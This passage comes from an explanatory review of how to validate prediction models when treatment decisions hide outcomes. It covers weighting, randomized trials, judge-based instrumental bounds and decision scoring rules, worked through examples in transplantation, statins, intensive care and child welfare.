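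*Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which a hospital has no outcomes of its own yet. Its simulation varies the number of patients with known outcomes from 100 to 500 and the share with censored outcomes from 30 to 70 per cent. It records the width of the bounds and how often each method supports the better forecast, supports the worse one or defers the decision. These frequencies would be useful in simulations of changed policies too, because they are closer to what an evaluator needs to know than average bias. However, the auxiliary models all had the right form, so the study doesn't show how often a wrong model would lead to the wrong choice.

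### What the designers had to choose

One simulated example is enough to show that a method fails under stated conditions. Simulations can also reveal mistakes in a proof or in software. They can't show how often the simulated conditions occur in hospitals, because the researchers chose them. For instance, the point at which correction starts to do harm depends on how strong they made the hidden factor and the treatment.

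The simulated data are also much tidier than real data. None of the four main studies used more than three recorded predictors. In most scenarios, treatment decisions followed a logistic formula, which the researchers then fitted with a logistic regression. Real doctors follow no such formula, and their records have missing values, wrong start dates and several versions of a treatment under one name. The "wrong" models in these studies mostly left out a squared term or changed the shape of a curve, and these may be smaller errors than people make with thirty variables.

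Evaluators can get more relevant answers by simulating from their own validation data, keeping the real patients and the estimated treatment probabilities and simulating only the outcomes. This would show how noisy each corrected score is likely to be with those patients, and whether some kinds of patient almost never follow the target policy. The strength of any hidden confounder would still be a guess, so evaluators could repeat the simulation over a range of strengths to find where the corrected score starts to do worse than the uncorrected one.

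## Data in which chance chose the policy

When a lottery decides who gets treatment, the evaluator no longer has to guess how strong a hidden confounder is. In the earlier example, half of the high-risk patients were frail and doctors favoured the frail ones for treatment, so the 100 they left untreated had an event frequency of 0.28 instead of 0.40. A lottery that treated three quarters of the high-risk patients would on average leave 50 frail patients and 50 others untreated. These 100 patients would have 30 + 10 = 40 events, which gives the correct frequency of 0.40 even though nobody recorded frailty.

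A lottery therefore makes exchangeability true by design. It also guarantees positivity if every patient has some chance of each action, and the evaluator knows the propensities without modelling them. Weights would still be necessary if the lottery gave low-risk patients a one in six chance of treatment and high-risk patients a three in four chance, because the untreated group would again contain too few high-risk patients. The weights would be the same as before. Most trials give every patient the same chance of treatment, so the weights are equal and the subset score is right.

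### What a lottery does not fix

Randomization decides which arm patients are assigned to, but not which treatment they go on to take. Suppose all thousand patients are in a no-treatment arm, but 200 of them get the drug elsewhere and it halves their risk. If those 200 are typical, the event frequency falls from 0.22 to 0.198, and a correct forecast of untreated risk gets an O:E ratio of 0.90. If all 200 are high-risk, the ratio is 0.82. The arm is still a fair test of a forecast for the policy "do not offer the drug". To test a forecast for "never take the drug", the evaluator has to censor people when they start the drug and weight those who remain. This requires exchangeability for the decision to start the drug, which was not randomized. Patients who drop out of the trial cause the same difficulty.

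Keogh and van Geloven add that trials often have strict entry criteria, small samples and short follow-up. An evaluator can reweight a trial to resemble a clinic's patients, but only if the trial admitted some patients of every kind the clinic sees. Small samples make estimates imprecise even in a perfect trial. In an arm of 200 people with an average risk of 0.22, the O:E ratio has a standard error of about 0.13.

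### Testing each forecast on its own arm

The International Stroke Trial randomly assigned 19,435 people with a suspected stroke to aspirin or no aspirin. Nguyen, Collins and colleagues (2020) used its data in *Counterfactual clinical prediction models could help to infer individualized treatment effects* to build and test two forecasts of death or dependency at six months. They put about two thirds of the patients in a development group and the rest in a test group, keeping each hospital's patients together. They fitted one logistic regression to the development group's aspirin arm and another to its control arm, using the same 23 predictors, and tested each on the matching arm of the test group.

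| Forecast | Patients in the matching test arm | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with aspirin | 3,460 | 0.798 | 1.009 | −0.011 |
| Risk without aspirin | 3,377 | 0.794 | 1.026 | −0.005 |

A slope of 1 means the forecasts are neither too extreme nor too moderate, and an intercept of 0 means they are neither too high nor too low overall. Both forecasts did very well, and the result doesn't depend on any assumption about why patients got aspirin.

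The forecasts that a trial can test depend on what it assigned. Patients in the aspirin arm were to take it for 14 days, so neither arm tests a forecast for taking or avoiding aspirin for the full six months. The trial also assigned heparin, another drug against clotting, separately and at random. "Without aspirin" therefore means a policy in which about half of the patients get heparin. To test a forecast of risk with neither drug, an evaluator would have to use only the patients assigned to neither. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* reports 4,860 such patients in the whole trial.

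### Accurate risks do not imply accurate benefits

A patient deciding whether to take aspirin wants to know how much it would lower their risk, and good forecasts of the risk with and without aspirin can still get that difference wrong. If each forecast is typically off by 0.03 for a given patient and the errors are unrelated, the predicted benefit is typically off by about 0.04, which is about three times the average benefit of 0.013 in the trial.

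This is hard to detect from the AUC. In the tutorial, a model with the same odds ratio for aspirin in every patient had an AUC of 0.79 on the data used to fit it, about the same as the AUC of Nguyen and colleagues' forecasts. Age, consciousness and neurological signs predict who will die or become dependent, and a forecaster can learn that without learning anything about who benefits from aspirin.

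Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, show that a model can predict outcomes better than another model but predict the benefit of treatment worse. They simulated 1,000 patients with a continuous outcome. One model left out some predictors of the outcome but included the two characteristics that changed the treatment's effect. The other had more predictors but left out one of those two characteristics. The second model's typical error was smaller for outcomes (1.03 against 1.08) but larger for benefit (0.42 against 0.12).

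In real data, nobody can compute that last pair of numbers, because each patient has an outcome under only one treatment. The evaluator can instead group patients with similar predicted benefits and estimate each group's average benefit from the difference in outcomes between its two arms. *Calibration for benefit* is agreement between the predicted and estimated benefits across the groups. The comparison is fair if the forecaster did not use these patients' outcomes to make the predictions.

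Nguyen and colleagues did this with two groups. Their forecasts implied that aspirin would help 74 per cent of patients and not the other 26 per cent. In the test hospitals, aspirin lowered the risk of a bad outcome by 3.3 percentage points in the first group (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 6.1). In the second group, it raised the risk by 1.6 points (95 per cent interval from a reduction of 2.9 to an increase of 6.1). They conclude that aspirin may harm a quarter of stroke patients. The evidence for that is weak, because the 4.9-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.7.

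A later study of the same trial, *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for doubt. It tested 17 methods, including separate logistic regressions for the two arms, and scored their predicted effects against the assumption that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. On the test data, 14 of the 16 methods with a result scored below zero, meaning they predicted worse than that assumption. The separate logistic regressions scored 0.69 on the training data and −1.70 on the test data. The methods also failed when the researchers trained them on this trial and tested them on a Chinese trial of about 20,000 patients, or the reverse.

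The researchers blame overfitting or poor design of the methods. Aspirin's effect may also vary little with anything the trials recorded, in which case no method could have found much variation. In their simulations with 20,000 patients and an effect that did vary, logistic regressions of the right form predicted the effect accurately.

### The c-index for benefit

Chen, Aebersold and colleagues also report the *c-for-benefit*, a popular adaptation of the c-index. The evaluator pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one and takes the difference in their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit, which is 1, 0 or −1. The score is the probability that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the one with the larger observed benefit also has the larger predicted benefit. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on the test data. A random forest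 scored 0.97 on its training data and 0.49 on the test data.

The drop from 0.97 is clear evidence of overfitting, but a test score near 0.5 is weaker evidence of a poor forecast than it seems. Suppose everyone's untreated risk is 0.60, and treatment lowers it to 0.50 for half of the patients and does nothing for the rest. A forecast that identified the two halves perfectly would get a c-for-benefit of only 0.53, because most of the variation in observed benefit is due to chance.

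That figure assumes that, within each half, a patient's outcome with treatment is unrelated to the same patient's outcome without it. If the treatment instead never harmed anyone, the c-for-benefit based on patients' own two outcomes would be 0.76. A trial would produce the same data in both cases. *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2022) makes this point in general and proves that the measure is improper. In one of its examples, the best possible forecast scores 0.49, which is worse than guessing. The score can also change, in one extreme case by 0.25, depending on whether the evaluator pairs patients by their characteristics or by their predicted benefit.

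*Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) offers a version that uses modelled probabilities instead of matched pairs. This version does not protect against overfitting, at least as Chen, Aebersold and colleagues applied it. Their random forest with a separate model for each arm had the best test score on it (0.62) but the worst result in the comparison with a constant effect.

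### Whether following the forecast would help

It is often more useful to ask what would happen if doctors followed the forecast's recommendations. In a randomized trial, some patients are assigned by chance to the treatment that the forecast recommends and others to the opposite. Comparing the two groups' outcomes estimates the gain from following the recommendations rather than doing the opposite. Efthimiou and colleagues call this gain *population benefit*.

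They applied this to 1,032 people whose depression had not gone into remission on the drug sertraline. The trial randomly assigned them to add mirtazapine or switch to it. Depression went into remission in 36 per cent of those who added mirtazapine and 31 per cent of those who switched.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for remission | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Slope of observed on predicted benefit, five groups (ideal: 1) | −0.52 | 0.15 |
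| Population benefit, percentage points (95% interval) | 2.1 (−2.9 to 7.2) | 6.3 (1.2 to 11.2) |

The two forecasts look equally good on AUC, but the trees look better on benefit. Even so, the trees are of doubtful use, because adding mirtazapine for everybody already has a population benefit of 4.7 points, and following the trees instead would raise remission by only a further 0.5 points (−3.0 to 3.9).

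The slopes are also very uncertain. Each of the five groups has about 100 patients per arm, so its estimated benefit has a standard error of about 6.5 points, more than the average difference between the treatments. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that all their measures have limited power to distinguish between competing models, and suggest pooling several trials. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* extends the measures to the time until an event, where shorter follow-up or fewer events would increase the uncertainty.

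### Strict and lenient judges

Some courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and each judge then decides whom to release. The judges see similar defendants, so far as assignment is random, but release different shares of them. Misconduct before trial, such as failing to appear, is visible only for defendants whom a judge released.

Suppose three judges each decide 100 cases.

| Judge | Released | Released and committed misconduct | Lowest possible misconduct rate if all were released | Highest possible rate |
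|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 18% | 28% |
| B | 80 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| C | 70 | 12 | 12% | 42% |

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such differences to test risk scores by a method called *contraction*. The evaluator starts with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge A released and uses the score to detain the 20 riskiest. That leaves 70 released, as many as judge C released. If 8 of the 20 had committed misconduct, 10 cases of misconduct remain among the 70, compared with 12 for judge C. The score does better at the same release rate, and the evaluator has seen every outcome used in the comparison.

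The comparison tests the score's ranking but not its calibration. It also tests the score together with judge A, who had already detained ten people. A court that relied on the score alone might release some of those ten, whose outcomes are unknown. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* therefore describes both studies as reporting one value from a range that the data allow.

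The last two columns of the table lead to the range itself. If judge A had released everyone, the ten detained defendants would have added between 0 and 10 cases of misconduct to the 18 observed, so the rate is between 18 and 28 per cent. Because chance assigned the defendants, the rate should be the same for all three judges, apart from sampling error. It must therefore lie in all three ranges, between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, which here means between 20 and 28 per cent. In symbols, for each judge z and recorded facts x,

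P(released and misconduct | x, z) ≤ P(misconduct if released | x) ≤ P(released and misconduct | x, z) + P(detained | x, z).

These are *instrumental-variable bounds*, and the judge is the *instrument*, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Without the judges' identities, the 300 pooled cases give a worst-case range of 17 to 37 per cent, more than twice as wide. If the forecasts average 0.25, the O:E ratio is between 0.80 and 1.12. An evaluator who assumed that detained defendants were like released ones would get 0.83 and might wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too high. The same calculation among defendants with similar recorded facts gives limits for calibration and the Brier score.

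The bounds need two main assumptions. The first is that cases are assigned to judges at random, at least among cases with the same recorded facts, such as court and date. The second is that the judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release. The second assumption fails if lenient judges also impose looser supervision, because the conditions of release then differ from judge to judge.

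The bounds do not require the common further assumption that a stricter judge never releases anyone whom a more lenient judge would detain. In the table, judge B released fewer people than judge A but still saw more misconduct, so B presumably released some risky defendants whom A would have detained. Rambachan and colleagues think the assumption is particularly unlikely to hold for randomly assigned decision-makers.

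The limits are also subject to sampling error. With 100 cases per judge, each limit has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and picking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper one tends to make the range too narrow. Some researchers extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody. A straight line through the three judges gives 23 per cent, but nobody has observed such a judge, so this estimate depends on the assumption that the relationship is linear.

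### When the forecast chooses the action

So far the forecaster has had no influence over which outcomes the evaluator sees. That changes when a decision-maker asks for a forecast for each possible action, picks the action that looks best, and scores only the forecast for that action.

Suppose one treatment works 60 per cent of the time and another works 5 per cent of the time. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the decision-maker will choose the first treatment, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster falsely says that the first treatment never works, the decision-maker will choose the second, whose failure is easy to predict, and the expected score is a better 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The Brier score is proper for each treatment separately, but the forecaster can still improve it by steering the decision towards the more predictable treatment.

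The same thing can happen in *decision markets*, which Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts take turns revising a public set of forecasts, one for each action, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. When the decision-maker acts, the forecasts for the other actions are void. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this scheme does not reward honesty, and *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a short example.

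A company will invest in either solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she earns money for correcting the solar forecast.

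Their remedy has two parts. The decision-maker gives every action some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If R(a) is the probability of action a, the expert's expected score is

sum over actions of R(a) × [1/R(a)] × (expected score for the forecast of a) = sum over actions of (expected score for the forecast of a).

The probabilities cancel, as in inverse probability weighting, so the expert cannot gain by changing them. She does best by reporting honestly on every action, as if the company were going to try them all. A payment rule that depends on the action's probability in this way is called a *decision scoring rule*. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare it to marking exams when the teaching assistant has time for only one question on each. Students will prepare evenly if every question has some chance of being marked and counts in inverse proportion to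 that chance.

### A one-in-twenty chance and a twentyfold payment

Suppose the company pays the expert £900 times the amount by which she lowers the Brier score. The company now takes the better-looking investment with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. When it takes the other, dividing by 0.05 multiplies her payment by 20. The table shows her expected earnings when she gives her honest forecast of 1/3 for solar.

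| Her forecast for wind | Company always takes the better-looking option | 5% chance for the other, no division | 5% chance for the other, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 (honest) | £0 | £5 | £100 |
| 0 (false) | £100 | £88 | −£44 |

On average, her correction to the solar forecast is worth £100 if the company builds solar, and the false wind forecast costs her £144 if it builds wind. If payments are not divided by the probability of the option chosen, lying pays, because the company will probably never build wind and test her forecast. If they are divided, the false forecast has an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 × £144 = £144, which is more than she can gain from solar.

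Honesty is now the best strategy on average, but it is risky. In 95 per cent of cases the company builds wind and the honest expert gets nothing. In the other 5 per cent it builds solar, and she gains £6,000 if solar makes a loss and owes £6,000 if it makes a profit. Her average gain is £100, and she has a 1 in 60 chance of owing £6,000. The theory assumes that experts care only about the average, but many people would refuse this contract. If the chance of building solar were 1 in 100, the payments would be five times larger.

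The decision-maker cannot avoid this by setting an action's chance to zero, because then nothing the expert says about that action affects her pay. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market needs a positive chance for every action. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they cover only rare forecasts. The company doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance, as long as the experts believe that every action will have some chance of being chosen.

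Experts in a market may still report dishonestly if they think ahead, since one might mislead the others early on and profit from correcting them later. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that only the final forecaster knows the probability that will go into the score. Earlier forecasters can work out their average payment but not how much risk they are taking.

Experts may also care which action is chosen, like a surgeon whose income depends on operating. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that remove the incentive to push for a favoured decision. But according to Chen, Kash and colleagues, its model covers only events that the decision does not affect, so it would not cover the results of surgery.

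If the company only wants to know which investment to make, it can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay her a share of the profits. She then wants the most profitable investment too, and the company doesn't have to choose at random. But it gets no probabilities, so it has no forecast to validate.

A hospital could use the same small lottery to keep testing a forecast after adopting it. Suppose the forecast recommends treatment for high-risk patients and no treatment for low-risk ones, and the hospital follows the recommendation with probability 0.95 for each of the thousand patients. About 570 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients would go untreated. The hospital could use these 590 patients to test a forecast of untreated risk without hidden confounding of the assignment, but the effective sample size would be only about 116, because the 20 high-risk patients would have to represent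 400. If treatment halves risk, withholding it from those 20 would also lead to about four extra events.

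## Applications to ordinary records

Most evaluators work with records of decisions that doctors or officials made for their own reasons, not by lottery, and cannot look up the correct score. They can still catch some bad corrections by computing the corrected score in several ways and seeing whether the results agree, or by comparing the results with outside evidence, such as a drug's effect in trials. Published applications have used both checks, with mixed results.

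### Liver transplantation

Keogh and van Geloven applied artificial censoring and weighting to US registry data on 43,190 people who joined the liver transplant waiting list between January 2014 and April 2019. The forecasts give a patient's risk of dying, or leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The two target policies are "transplant now" and "no transplant now or later", because someone deciding who gets a donor liver needs to know each candidate's risk under both.

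Because a patient's prospects change during the wait, the researchers started a new record for each patient every 90 days on the list, and another on the day of any transplant. They used a random 70 per cent of the records to build the forecasts and the other 30 per cent, 49,966 records, to test them. For the no-transplant policy, they ended follow-up at transplant. For the transplant policy, they kept only the 7,146 test records that began on the day of a transplant, and weighted them to represent all the others.

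The researchers calculated the weights from sex, ethnicity, blood group, region, type of liver disease, diabetes and body mass index. They also used facts that change over time, including age, kidney function, tumours, complications such as fluid in the abdomen, and the MELD-Na score, which measures severity from blood tests. For the no-transplant policy, they updated the weights every 30 days. They used a second set of weights for people who left the list because they had improved or for other reasons.

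Keogh and van Geloven report subset scores for comparison, but no scores that ignore transplants altogether.

| Measure | No transplant, corrected | No transplant, subset | Transplant, corrected | Transplant, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.983 | 1.058 | 1.060 | 1.010 |
| c-index | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| AUC at three years | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.46% |

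Average calibration was good under both policies. The mean forecast was 54.1 per cent without a transplant and 11.7 per cent with one, so the O:E ratios imply average errors of about 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. Within groups of similar forecasts, low forecasts tended to be too low and high ones too high.

The correction is worth taking seriously because the weights include the severity score, blood group and location, which American allocation rules at the time relied on heavily. Hidden confounding is still possible, for instance if surgeons turned down a liver for a patient who looked too frail that week.

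The no-transplant result also depends on short follow-up. The 42,820 test records that began on the waiting list cover about ten months on average before an event, a transplant or some other end to follow-up. The three-year risk estimate therefore relies heavily on the minority who stayed on the list for a long time.

The test data are not independent of the data used to build the forecasts either, because the researchers split the data by record rather than by person. Based on the published counts, at least 79 per cent of the people in the test data also had records in the data used to build the forecasts. This overlap probably did little harm, since a regression with a few dozen coefficients can't encode the details of thousands of individual patients, but it would be a serious flaw with a more flexible model.

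### Calibrated forecasts that barely rank patients

The forecast of risk after a transplant has an O:E ratio near 1 and an AUC of only 0.55. These results are compatible because the forecasts cover a narrow range. Suppose half of all patients have a 10 per cent risk and the other half have a 14 per cent risk. A forecast that gives every patient the right risk is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.547. In most pairs of patients with different outcomes, the difference is due to chance, and no forecast based on the same facts could rank the patients better.

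Real patients may differ more than their forecasts do, because survival after a transplant also depends on the donor organ and the operation, and the forecast uses only facts about the recipient. We cannot tell from a low AUC whether the patients are alike or the forecast lacks the facts that distinguish them.

The transplant forecast's poor ranking may not matter much for allocation. If nearly everyone's risk after a transplant is about 12 per cent, the patients who gain most are those with the highest risk without one, and the no-transplant forecast ranks patients fairly well.

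### Brier scores that do not fit the AUC

The correction barely changed the AUC for the no-transplant policy (0.783 to 0.781) but raised the scaled Brier score from 18.2 to 66.8 per cent. A simple inequality shows that 66.8 per cent is too high.

Draw two patients at random, with forecasts p and p′, and let q be the event frequency. If the forecasts are calibrated, then

2 × AUC − 1 = average of |p − p′| ÷ 2q(1 − q), and

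scaled Brier score = average of (p − p′)² ÷ 2q(1 − q).

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so squaring the difference can't make it larger. The scaled Brier score of a calibrated forecast therefore cannot exceed 2 × AUC − 1. Miscalibration lowers the scaled score by raising the Brier score, so the limit also holds for a miscalibrated forecast, provided that higher forecasts go with higher event frequencies.

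| Policy and method | Limit implied by the AUC | Reported scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No transplant, corrected | 56.2% | 66.8% |
| No transplant, subset | 56.6% | 18.2% |
| Transplant, corrected | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| Transplant, subset | 15.6% | 0.46% |

Both corrected scores are above their limits. The excess is small enough to be noise for the transplant policy but large for the no-transplant policy. Realistic forecasts also fall well short of the limit. Calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 0.11 and 0.95 would have an AUC of 0.78 and a scaled Brier score of about 24 per cent. In the example with risks of 10 and 14 per cent, the scaled score is 0.4 per cent.

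One possible cause is the reference forecast, which gives everyone the average event frequency. Keogh and van Geloven estimate that frequency with a weighted sum of events. If the weights add up to too much or too little, the reference is a poor forecast and almost any model looks good by comparison. For example, if the weights were 50 per cent too large, the reference would be about 0.80 instead of 0.53, and a model with a true scaled score of 24 per cent would appear to score about 40 per cent. The same formula was almost exactly right on average in their simulations, so if the reference is the cause, the fault would be in the weights for these patients.

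I would therefore rely on the O:E ratios and AUCs more than on the scaled Brier scores.

 Both divide by the total weight, so an error in the overall size of the weights cancels out of them.

### Heart disease without statins

Boyer and colleagues tested forecasts of heart attack and stroke in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which recruited 6,814 people aged 45 to 84 in six American communities between 2000 and 2002. Under their target policy, nobody starts a statin for ten years. They kept 4,149 people who had no history of heart disease or statin use and met the other criteria in American guidelines for considering a statin. These people had 288 heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease during follow-up.

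The researchers fitted two forecasts on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Both forecasts use age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, blood-pressure medication and two cholesterol measurements. One is an ordinary logistic regression that ignores statins. The other ends follow-up when a person starts a statin and uses the recorded history of the people who remain to weight them. The scores are below, with standard errors in brackets.

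| Method | Brier score, ordinary forecast | Brier score, statin-free forecast | AUC, ordinary forecast | AUC, statin-free forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.069 (0.003) | 0.072 (0.003) | 0.710 (0.013) | 0.708 (0.014) |
| Conditional loss | 0.086 (0.005) | 0.085 (0.004) | 0.719 (0.015) | 0.727 (0.015) |
| Weighting | 0.109 (0.013) | 0.099 (0.009) | 0.753 (0.025) | 0.778 (0.029) |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 (0.006) | 0.087 (0.005) | 0.740 (0.023) | 0.751 (0.023) |

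The ordinary forecast scores better without correction, but the statin-free forecast scores better on both measures with all three corrected methods. A weighted calibration curve also shows that the ordinary forecast generally underestimates risk without statins. This error could affect treatment. Boyer (2023) reports in *New approaches to factual and counterfactual prediction modeling* that ordinary methods under-allocate statins by 5 percentage points at common treatment thresholds.

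The AUCs need checking before anyone cites them. In the text of the January 2025 preprint, the corrected AUCs are 3 to 10 per cent lower than the uncorrected ones, but in its table they are 1 to 10 per cent higher. The journal version should show which is right.

### How much disagreement is too much?

The corrected Brier scores range from 0.085 to 0.109, although all three methods estimate the same quantity for each forecast. Boyer and colleagues report that the differences are two to three standard errors and infer that at least one of the auxiliary models may be wrong.

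The methods use the same patients, so their errors are related, and the standard error of the difference between them isn't obvious. A common approximation, from the econometrician Jerry Hausman, applies when both estimates are right and one is as precise as possible. The variance of the difference is then the variance of the noisier estimate minus that of the more precise one. For the ordinary forecast, weighting and conditional loss differ by 0.023, with a standard error of about √(0.013² − 0.005²) = 0.012. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suspicious but could be chance. It would be better to resample the patients many times, calculate the difference in each resample, and report its spread.

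Trials give a second check. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* uses the trial estimate that statins cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25 per cent. Even if everyone in MESA had taken statins from the first day, withholding them would have raised the number of events by only about a third. For rare events, the Brier score of a reasonable forecast is roughly proportional to the event frequency, so withholding statins should have raised the score by no more than about a third.

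The weighted score for the ordinary forecast is 58 per cent above the uncorrected one. Conditional loss and the doubly robust method give increases of 25 and 30 per cent. These are below the ceiling but still look high, because only some people started statins, and they did so during follow-up. All the corrected scores may therefore be too high, especially the weighted one, though sampling error could explain part of the excess.

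Another possible cause is the bias that Keogh and van Geloven found in the "never treated" subset, which contains too many people with early events. Boyer and colleagues appear to have modelled starting a statin during follow-up as a single decision when they calculated the corrected scores. If so, their weights would not remove this bias. All three methods could then share it, so agreement between them would not show that their results were correct.

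The records also have gaps. Participants reported their statin use only at occasional examinations, so the researchers picked each starting month at random from the interval between two examinations. They also dropped people who were lost to follow-up or who first died of something else. In earlier work, they used the same cohort to estimate the effect of statins and compared the result with published trials. That comparison is a useful check on the recorded confounders, but it does not test the simpler models used for the scores.

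### Using a trial result instead of weights

An evaluator who trusts the trials of a treatment can use their results to correct the outcomes directly. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* estimates when each person's follow-up would have ended without statins, then scores the forecast against those times.

Suppose a man has a constant risk of a heart attack, starts a statin after four years and has a heart attack after eight. The statin cut his risk by a quarter, so his four years on it carried as much risk as three years without it. His statin-free time is therefore 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 years. The study uses a more general version in which risk changes with age or time. (Its printed formula multiplies the time on statins by exp(0.75), or about 2.1, which would move the heart attack later. This is presumably a misprint for 0.75.)

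This method doesn't require the evaluator to know why doctors prescribed statins, so a hidden reason for prescribing cannot bias it as it biases weights. But it assumes that the trial effect applies equally to everyone, including people who stopped taking their pills. If the true reduction in these patients was smaller than in the trial, say 15 per cent, the reconstructed heart attacks come too early, and a correct forecast appears to underestimate risk.

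Researchers can also use the same comparison to estimate a treatment's effect. Meijerink, Penning de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, study a method from radiotherapy in which a forecast built before a new treatment was introduced predicts how patients who received it would have done on the old one. The gap between those predictions and the patients' actual outcomes estimates the new treatment's effect. This works only if the forecast is right for the new patients. The evaluator cannot use a single gap both to test the forecast and to measure the treatment's effect, so they must know either the forecast's accuracy or the effect from another source.

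### Repeated forecasts with statins and blood-pressure drugs

This problem arises on a much larger scale in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, which uses British primary-care records on 4 million people to forecast cardiovascular disease with and without preventive treatment, including statins and blood-pressure drugs. The forecasts also have to stay consistent when a patient is reassessed.

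A simple model can fail that requirement by counting a drug's benefit twice. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent risk and a systolic blood pressure of 140. A drug would cut the risk by a fifth by lowering the pressure to 130, so the forecast with treatment is 8 per cent. At the next visit, the patient is taking the drug and has a pressure of 130. A model that cuts the risk by a fifth for the drug and by another fifth for the lower pressure now gives 6.4 per cent instead of 8, although only the changes assumed in the first forecast have happened.

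The researchers first fixed this by continuing to use the blood pressure from before treatment. A more flexible model, which represents each treatment through its effects on risk factors, was less well calibrated. Its calibration curve was on average 0.005 from the diagonal. Their final model starts from an ordinary forecast at the first visit and adds the assumed causal effects of later changes. This reduced the average distance from the diagonal to 0.001.

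Comparing forecasts across visits is a useful check because it needs no outcomes. Two forecasts that contradict each other cannot both be right, whatever would have happened to the patient. But passing the check is weak evidence of accuracy, since forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

The excellent calibration came from outcomes reconstructed with assumed treatment effects. Every weighting method instead showed miscalibration, and the treatment effects recovered under the same assumptions were reversed. The researchers could not tell whether the model or the weights were wrong.

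Sampling error is a much less likely explanation here than in MESA, given the size of the data. The reversed effects are evidence against the weights, because trials have shown that these drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes. According to the study, ordinary prediction models commonly estimate the effect of blood-pressure drugs in the wrong direction, as one would expect if doctors prescribe them to people at higher risk for reasons the records only partly capture.

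Even if the weights are faulty, the forecast may also be wrong. It agrees with the reconstructed outcomes partly because both rely on the same assumptions about treatment effects. A more informative test would use patients whose treatment was randomly assigned, or at least reconstruct the outcomes with effects from trials that were not used to build the model.

### Intensive care

Weighting is harder in intensive care. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* scores its forecasts for intensive-care patients with a weighted Brier score and compares them with a weighted benchmark.

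Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, to patients who are deteriorating, and may act on bedside signs before they are recorded. A patient who goes without the drug may therefore be healthier than the recorded measurements suggest. The weights would then make survival without the drug look too high in both the benchmark and the Brier score. Since the two checks could fail together, their agreement is weak evidence against hidden confounding. Comparing the weighted treatment effect with a trial in similar patients would be a more independent check.

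### Child welfare calls

A trial may not be available for comparison when the decision is whether to investigate a family. Coston and colleagues used records of over 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide after each call whether to open an investigation. The outcome is whether someone refers the case again within six months, and the target policy is not to investigate.

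The researchers compared a forecast fitted to all the records with one fitted only to the calls that staff did not investigate. Their correction used details of the call and the recorded history of everyone involved. The all-records forecast did better on the observed outcomes, but the forecast fitted to uninvestigated calls, which predicts risk without investigation, did better on the doubly robust scores.

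Scoring only the uninvestigated calls would not reliably measure how accurately a forecast ranks all calls, because they include too few cases in which the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. Staff are more likely to investigate those cases, which also come with more information, so a forecast may rank them more accurately than cases with little history.

The doubly robust result also has weaknesses. A screener who hears the caller's voice may judge how credible the call is, and the records may not capture that judgement. The outcome model may also resemble the forecast of risk without investigation, as it did in the researchers' simulation, which would bias the comparison in that forecast's favour.

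Coston and colleagues also tested how well each forecast predicted whether a child would later be placed in care outside the home. The all-records forecast had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, and the forecast of risk without investigation had an AUC of 0.62. This comparison uses neither weights nor an outcome model, so it is separate evidence for the ranking from the corrected scores.

An example shows how a forecast can do badly on the most serious cases. Suppose 100 families give little cause for concern and 100 give a lot. Without an investigation, 20 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second would have another referral. Staff investigate 10 families in the first group and 90 in the second, and an investigation prevents four fifths of these referrals. The recorded referral rates are then about 18 per cent in the first group and 14 per cent in the second. A forecast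 fitted to all the records would give the second group a lower risk than the first, and if most placements came from the second group, the forecast's AUC for placement would be below 0.5.

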